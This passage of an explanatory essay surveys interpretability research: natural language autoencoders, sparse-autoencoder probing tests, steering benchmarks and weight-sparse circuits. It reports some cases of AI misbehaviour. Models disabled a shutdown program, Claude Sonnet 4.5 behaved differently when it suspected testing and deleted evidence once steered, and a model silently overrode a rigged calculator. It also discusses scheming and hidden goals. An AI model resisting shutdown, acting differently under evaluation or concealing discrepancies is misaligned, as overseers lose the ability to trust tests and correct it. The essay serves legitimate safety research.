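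These are real improvements on hard tests, but most of the answers an auditor gets are still wrong, and the auditor has little help in spotting which ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that the oracles often guess and are not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct.

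The wording of a question can also influence the answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may say yes just because the idea is plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this by not asking a question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser writes a short description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, but uses English in place of a learned dictionary, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the features mean. The researchers measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture, which was 60% to 80%. Always guessing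 the average activation would capture none. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude to keep the text readable.

The descriptions have helped auditors at Anthropic find problems they weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model switched language, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The auditors also use the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

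In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The researchers used a top-down method to form the hypothesis and a bottom-up method to test it, much as the proposals for working at several levels would recommend.

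Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Some failures were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

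### How often the descriptions are wrong

Much of what the descriptions say is invented. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. It used a language model to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text that had produced the activation. Between 76.3 and 92.6 percent of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

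Yet a second language model that saw only the descriptions could answer 79.4 to 85.7 percent of classification questions about the original text, such as its topic and sentiment. The descriptions usually convey the gist but contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern, and advise readers to trust themes more than particulars, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words more than those that appear once. The error rate is also hard to interpret, because a claim that lacks support in the text can still describe something the model was representing, and nobody can check that directly.

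More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims became more common. An invented name can still help the reconstructor if it resembles the right one, so training may reward it.

Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly narrows it down to the first two. Their average is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess. Lek and colleagues devised a training signal that can reward such partial information. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

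In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a more direct remedy, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. They also found that long training made the descriptions less useful for some purposes, including identifying how a model had solved mathematics problems, even while reconstruction continued to improve.

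*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection. An accurate description of an activation identifies what the model represents at that point, but not how it got there or what it will do next. Karvonen and colleagues similarly conceded that their oracles offer no way to examine the mechanism behind an answer. The evidence so far supports the objection. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

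## Why did some researchers give up on complete reverse-engineering?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering in 2025 because its members were disappointed with the progress and simpler methods kept doing better on practical tasks. There is good evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), until then the team's main tool, were less useful than researchers had hoped, but that evidence is less directly relevant to whether anyone will ever fully understand a network.

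### What the team stopped and what it does now

In April 2024, the team at Google DeepMind mainly wanted to scale SAEs up to larger models and do more basic research on them. Later that year it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The team hoped that SAEs would eventually turn any activation into something people could read, which would make most other interpretability work easier.

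By March 2025 the team no longer prioritized this research. In their December statement, Nanda and colleagues went further and dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems it thinks people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

The team also widened its scope beyond using a model's internals to explain its behaviour. It now also uses internals for other purposes, such as monitoring a model for misuse, and sometimes explains behaviour without them, for example by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one project, the team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. It found some signs that the model suspected it was being tested, along with statements such as "My trust in reality is fading".

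Nanda and colleagues base the new approach on two premises. Their main priority is that AGI goes well, and they want their work to pay off within about ten years, with extra weight on the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. But they would keep roughly the same approach if they had other practical goals, or if AGI were 20 years away. They believe that long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, and that research goes faster when each step gives feedback. The argument depends mostly on this belief, since someone who expects the important discoveries to come without such steps could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

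Some researchers changed course in 2025 partly because models had begun to deceive users, exploit flaws in their training and notice when they were being tested, so these problems could be studied directly. The other reason was that reverse-engineering remained difficult. SAEs still reconstructed activations with a large error, and self-repair made it hard to interpret experiments that removed a component. Models had also begun to use tools and write long, partly random chains of reasoning, which made their computation much harder to trace. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They think interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb.

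They claim that ambitious work is one of several approaches that might work, and that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good on a different one. They do not claim that ambitious work is useless or should stop.

### SAEs and harmful requests

The team's negative report of March 2025 was based on a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should already make it possible to do something that was hard without them. They looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage, and settled on detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

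The baseline was an ordinary linear probe, trained on all the activations in one layer. The SAE version could use only a few features. The researchers expected it to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less able to learn accidental patterns. They trained both on some jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test on unfamiliar requests had 3,850.

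They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A set of about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, where the researchers had predicted it would do better. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information, since a linear probe trained on their reconstructions did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original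 activations.

This was a fair test of a specific prediction, but it covered one concept in one model, and a baseline that scores 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original reasoning, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe might outperform even a perfect SAE. The SAE had also helped the probe by revealing flaws in the dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was for question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other accidental differences before they trained the final classifiers.

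Smith and colleagues said that they would not have changed direction because of this result alone. They also relied on other projects that had found shortcomings in SAEs. The team seems to have already been moving towards applications. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, the Google DeepMind team's list of its own posts, includes a hiring notice for applied interpretability research just before the negative report.

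### 113 tests of detection

In another of the projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on a much larger scale. They collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared classifiers built on SAE features with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

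With plenty of clean data, they expected little benefit from SAEs. They therefore also tested four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data.** The classifiers had as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced data.** One answer was much more common than the other, at the extreme in 95 percent of examples.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers reversed up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed data.** The test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

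A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best one can easily mistake luck for an advantage. To avoid this with clean, scarce and unbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses a method for each data set using only validation data. They then tested whether adding SAEs to the options improved the practitioner's results on separate test data. With clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs did not meaningfully improve results with scarce or unbalanced data either. For wrong labels and changed data, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage for the SAE.

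A feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at identifying the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature had responded to the English words rather than the idea, although its label did not indicate this.

The study also shows how much the results for SAEs depend on the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs when a classifier could use every word of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their data sets. SAEs beat the baselines 2.2 percent of the time when both used only the last word, and 19.6 percent of the time when only the SAEs could use the whole text. When the baselines could also use the whole text in a comparable way, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

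*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied the paper, called the results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier version. It also warned that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. A series of new SAE designs had reduced this error, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, the newer ones were not significantly better at detection. Nanda and colleagues later regretted spending much of 2024 on such improvements, because they did not know how small the error had to be or what they could do with an SAE that reached that level.

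Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a network's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage, so their results do not show that SAEs find the wrong features. Their study was also not fully independent of the DeepMind report, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

### A benchmark for steering

The best outside evidence came from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Stanford. *AxBench* tested whether different methods could detect a concept in a text and make a model include the concept in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two in the 9-billion version.

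For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as zero if any of the scores is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets nothing.

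| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
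| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. SAEs did worse at both steering and detection than the difference of averages, which needs only some labelled examples and a subtraction. Linear artificial tomography, the top-down procedure that Zou and colleagues had introduced with representation engineering, also did poorly, scoring lower than SAEs at steering and only slightly higher at detection.

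The two rows for SAEs suggest that bad labels caused much of their trouble with detection. Software had labelled the features, often by the words that activated them. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature instead, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so bad labels could not explain all of the SAEs' problems.

A year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that better feature selection could help with steering too. They matched SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to Wu and colleagues' score for LoRA, although prompting was still better.

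This rebuttal is only partial, because LoRA's score came from the original concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used common, simply worded topics, on which prompting also did better. They describe steering with features as controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production. They still value it as a check on interpretations, because a feature that makes a model write about baseball is probably related to baseball.

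### What SAEs are good for

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for and could collect examples of it. SAEs learn their features without labels, so they should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Nanda and colleagues also came to see SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but they think a researcher with a clear target does better to build a data set for it.

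Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. SAEs helped them do so. Nanda and colleagues count this as a success, but note that the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so in some cases an SAE may have served as an elaborate search engine.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two researchers working with the team, made another discovery by accident while using SAEs to study why models make things up. They found some features that seemed to activate only for people and things the model knew facts about, and others that seemed to activate only for those it didn't. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. A probe could also have found such features, but only if someone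 had first thought to look for them.

Even for discovery, part of the advantage of SAEs is convenience. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature for ungrammatical text to find many wrong labels in a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then found that ordinary logistic regression also revealed the wrong labels. However, the feature was better than logistic regression at judging the mislabelled sentences, and an SAE can separate several influences that a single probe would mix.

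Researchers have therefore kept using SAEs. Three weeks after its pragmatic statement, the DeepMind team announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its free collection. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that searched training transcripts for places where features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, then filtered the results for worrying behaviour.

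### The model that noticed the tests

Nanda and colleagues think the strongest argument for their approach is its results, rather than the failures of SAEs. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The company put the model in staged situations where it could misbehave without apparent risk of discovery. On 100 of these prompts, the model never misbehaved, but it wrote in more than 80 percent of its answers that the situation looked like a test.

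Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reports that researchers first compared the finished model with an earlier version from its training. SAE features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content had become more active on the test prompts. This suggested that the model represented the situations as artificial, perhaps even when its responses did not mention this.

They then steered the model away from such representations, using ten SAE features and four directions made from contrasting prompts. One of those four was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of cases.

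In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had secretly shared its company's techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Normally it refused to delete it, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from the idea of testing, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had affected its original answer.

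The effect varied a good deal between sets of tests:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour of the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Nanda and colleagues say that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of evaluation instead of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. But Anthropic thought that part of the improvement was real, because even with steering, the new model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor. The company also suggested that noticing a test might remind the model of its principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Apollo Research, which tested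 the model independently, told Anthropic it could not rule out that awareness of evaluation partly explained the low rates of deception.

The researchers steered with ten random SAE features to check whether any strong disturbance might make the model misbehave, and none of the features did. They could not rule out that their directions mixed the idea of a test with the idea of good behaviour. In that case, steering would have weakened the model's ethics as well as its suspicion that it was being tested.

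Contrasting prompts matched or beat SAE features at steering, but the case is less clear as a comparison of the two methods. Nanda and colleagues say that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, despite years of work on SAEs. They would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. But the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand and scaled the two kinds of direction differently, so the experiment was not designed to rank them. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, the contrast between fictional and real scenarios and the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content were the two directions that stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour. The SAE had also helped researchers work out what the model was reacting to.

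It succeeded without a circuit diagram. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand the mechanism and hoped circuit-finding methods might later explain it.

### A model that would not shut down

The DeepMind team's own example did not involve looking inside a model. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems on a computer and told it that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The model could find and disable the shutdown program, and sometimes did, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

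This could mean that the model was trying to preserve itself, which is one of the behaviours safety researchers fear most. Examining the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the team began by reading its reasoning. The model seemed confused. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes put the problems first. If this explanation was right, a clearer prompt should remove the behaviour, so the team added an instruction that shutting down took priority over everything else. The model then always complied.

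The team stopped there because changing the wording had confirmed the explanation. The evidence is convincing for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this situation, but it does not cover other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why, because those models' weights are not public.

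The method also depends on a model writing down the reasoning that matters. Nanda and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning and studying its internals can both mislead, and they no longer think work on internals is inherently more rigorous. They think rigour comes more from trying to disprove an explanation and combining evidence from several sources.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods first

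A proxy task is meant to stop researchers from fooling themselves. To derive one, Nanda and colleagues start with a way research could help AGI go well, for example by letting people check how future models would really behave. This requires models that do not act differently during tests, a goal they call a North Star. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the proxy task is to stop a current model from acting differently during tests. A task is good enough if success on it would make a researcher more confident of reaching the larger goal.

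Researchers sometimes have to create a problem before they can study it. Hua, for example, trained models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

The team also gives an example from fine-tuning, where the data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a capable model might notice signs that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, turned this problem into a task in which every training example contained a misleading cue. They had to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

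Once researchers have a task, the team advises them to try the simplest methods first and develop something more complicated only if these fail. The simple methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, training a probe, steering, and writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. Nanda and colleagues say that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. The team does not object to a complicated method that does better on an important task.

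When people optimise for a proxy task, it tends to stop measuring what they care about. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model writes that it ought to lie. It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss every competent liar. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at a proxy task without serving the task's goal.

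Today's models may also be too easy a test. A commenter on their statement noted that writing the start of a model's answer for it works partly because current models don't guard against this, though more capable ones probably will. The commenter would therefore test methods on model organisms that can recognize the technique, even though they are artificial. Nanda replied that a good example in a real model is better when one exists, because findings from artificial models may not carry over.

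### Does a task score measure understanding?

Task scores also tend to reward any method that beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A direction that suppresses a behaviour gets the same score even if no one knows why it works. If the field rewarded only these scores, researchers could collect many useful tricks while learning little about networks.

Nanda and colleagues answer that researchers can choose tasks that require understanding, such as searching for a hidden goal or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving anyone. Even a claim about internals can have consequences outside interpretability. The team had earlier claimed that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. This implied that removing the direction would make the model comply with harmful requests, and it did. They add that someone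 who proposes a new method has to show that it beats simpler ones, while someone who proposes an explanation only has to make nontrivial predictions that turn out to be right.

This is a good answer for well-chosen tasks, but some of the team's examples test less understanding than others. The refusal experiment shows that a direction matters but not what produces it. Researchers changed a behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they could not explain, and Nanda and colleagues classify this as using a model's internals, not as interpretability. The shutdown case comes closer to meeting the objection, because the team proposed an explanation and derived a prediction from it.

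Researchers disagree about how to judge work that has not yet produced useful results. Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, like everything else. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that important discoveries rarely come from such planning, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues allow that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they think there is already too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. This is only their impression, and they admit it is hard to tell how many people are really working on full reverse-engineering.

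### Older doubts

Many of these arguments are older than the experiments. In early 2023, months before the papers that popularized SAEs for language models, Stephen Casper argued in a series of forum posts that interpretability researchers should show that their tools solve practical engineering problems. The series includes *EIS V*, the post about rediscovered ideas. Nanda and colleagues thank Casper and several others for making their points before they did, and their colleague Rohin Shah for being right about many of those points much earlier.

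Dan Hendrycks had doubts even earlier. In a comment on the pragmatic statement, he recalled leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he was sceptical of the mechanistic approach. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and partly blamed the community's admiration for Chris Olah.

The results of 2025 help to explain why the DeepMind team changed its mind, but not why Casper and Hendrycks were sceptical. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had expected them to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data, but when it tested this, it found the expectation largely false. Hendrycks was right that SAEs would disappoint people, but linear artificial tomography, which he had helped to develop, was even worse at steering than the SAEs in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

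## What is the case for still seeking full understanding?

The case for full understanding rests on two claims that Leo Gao made in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, his personal response to the DeepMind team's statement. First, researchers will sometimes need to look inside a model to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. Second, what they learn about a model is more likely to apply to later models if they know why it behaves as it does. Gao's main evidence comes from very small models, and he concedes that every current method fails the strictest tests.

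### Same behaviour, different reasons

Gao's first claim matters most for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while pretending to cooperate. A scheming model and an honest one might give the same answers on every test. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment rules out very little, and the programmer can be misled. A debugger shows what the program is doing as it runs and often exposes several false assumptions at once.

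Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point earlier in 2025 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he compared testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He thought the debate about AI risk was so polarised because nobody had caught a model thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts in real use. People therefore had to argue from theory, which some found compelling and others laughable.

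Behavioral tests are sometimes enough. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled its shutdown program, the DeepMind team showed that the model had been confused just by rewording the instructions. This worked because a confused model and a self-preserving one would probably respond differently to the new wording. However, a self-preserving model that detected what the testers were looking for could behave like the confused one.

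The second claim is about future models, which Gao expects to look very different from today's. Researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, just as people who fix software by toggling settings until it works can't tell when it will break again. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

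This second claim is weaker than the first because it assumes that future models will share mechanisms with current ones, much as Olah assumed that features and circuits recur across networks. A perfect account of one model would be of little use for a successor that worked differently.

### Training a model to be readable

Gao's best evidence comes from his own team's paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. After every training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training,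 until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they used an automatic search called pruning to look for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it to a fixed standard. A node is a single neuron or a single channel (one of the numbers that an attention head or the residual stream carries), so it is much smaller than an attention head. During the search, they froze every node outside the set at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation.

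In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello` it should write `")`, and after `print('hello` it should write `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
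2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value and copies this to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this explanation uses 9 of them.

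A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the output of an open-bracket detector over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two if the list was long enough. In tests, the full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

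This is some of the best evidence for Gao's second claim, because an explanation of one model predicted an error in others. It doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

The team spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The third tracks whether a variable holds a string or a set, and the researchers could only partly interpret it. In a comment on Gao's forum announcement of the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

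### What the clean circuits cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and waste most of their capacity on scattered ones. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so nobody will build a leading model this way. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero also makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

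Gao's essay compares these circuits with the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022, whose parts are whole attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao's team explained behaviours that he considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained its models to have small circuits, whereas Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing model. Gao acknowledges in a footnote that this makes the comparison harder, and guesses that the method can be extended to existing models.

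The paper includes a fairer comparison, in which the team pruned a sparse model and a dense one that were equally good at predicting text. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that his team accepts the downside of having to train new models because the circuits are so clean. To try to connect sparse models to existing ones, the team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao hopes bridges could eventually help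 explain a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception.

Researchers may not need new models for everything. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of existing language models are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Cammarata and others at Goodfire published consistent results the same year.

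### Testing whether an explanation is true

A small circuit that does the task may still not be how the model does it. The most demanding test commonly discussed is causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research proposed in 2022. A researcher first states exactly what each part of the network computes. A program then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

Some replacements swap activations that are equivalent according to the explanation. If a neuron records only whether a quotation mark is double, its activation from one prompt with a double mark should work just as well in any other prompt with one. Other replacements take parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation and give them activations from another prompt chosen at random. The program makes many replacements at once, and the explanation passes if the model does the task as well as before.

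Mean ablation is an easier test to pass than causal scrubbing. Suppose the string circuit gives the right mark a lead of 3 points, and a node outside the circuit adds another 4. The node's value is 4 for double marks and −4 for single ones, so its average is 0. Mean ablation sets the node to 0, and the model still gets the right answer with a lead of 3, so the node looks irrelevant. Causal scrubbing gives the node its value from a random prompt, which favours the wrong mark by 4 points about half the time. The lead of 3 then becomes a deficit of 1, which shows that the model does use the node.

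Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. They don't think mean ablation is much too lenient, because freezing a node at an unusual value should hurt a circuit more often than help it. Also, when they deleted the circuits from the full models, performance on the tasks collapsed. But in early experiments, even random replacement of the supposedly irrelevant nodes was a much harder test than mean ablation.

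In his essay, Gao goes further and says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures anyone can think of. Researchers therefore have to use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. He doesn't see this as a serious problem, because AI developers have progressed very fast without agreeing on a definition of AGI. He thinks the greater difficulty is that nobody wants to publish a result that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than an older one. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

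However, researchers can't track their progress with a measure on which everything scores zero. Gao's claim that ambitious work gets good feedback therefore depends on the weaker measures, and evidence that these can be misleading appeared two months after his essay. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tried to make the pruning method find circuits that weren't there.

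In one experiment, he used pruning to look for a circuit that completed "when rita went to the woods" with "when" and the same sentence about a boy with "is". The model had no reason to have learned this nonsensical task, but he still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, which chose between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

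Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the first name, but the two names always had opposite genders in Drori's pruning data, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 81 percent of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that trick. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and got almost all of these sentences wrong. In other cases, a node had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

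Drori blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about sparse training. His results also don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits, because he set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average. This made his circuits smaller, but he later suspected it also made them less faithful. The bracket circuit has further support because it predicted a mistake that the full model made. Even a readable circuit deserves less trust if it hasn't been tested this way.

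Later work also strengthened the case for sparse training. Gao had conceded that a random neuron or connection in his models was usually much harder to interpret than one in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

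Attribution graphs, the more scalable route to ambitious understanding, have a faithfulness problem too. Drori expected them to do better than his pruned circuits but wanted someone to check. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports such a check on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right outputs but hid the real mechanism. Anthropic's researchers had seen something similar in their chain of Copenhagen features.

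### Taking the weights apart

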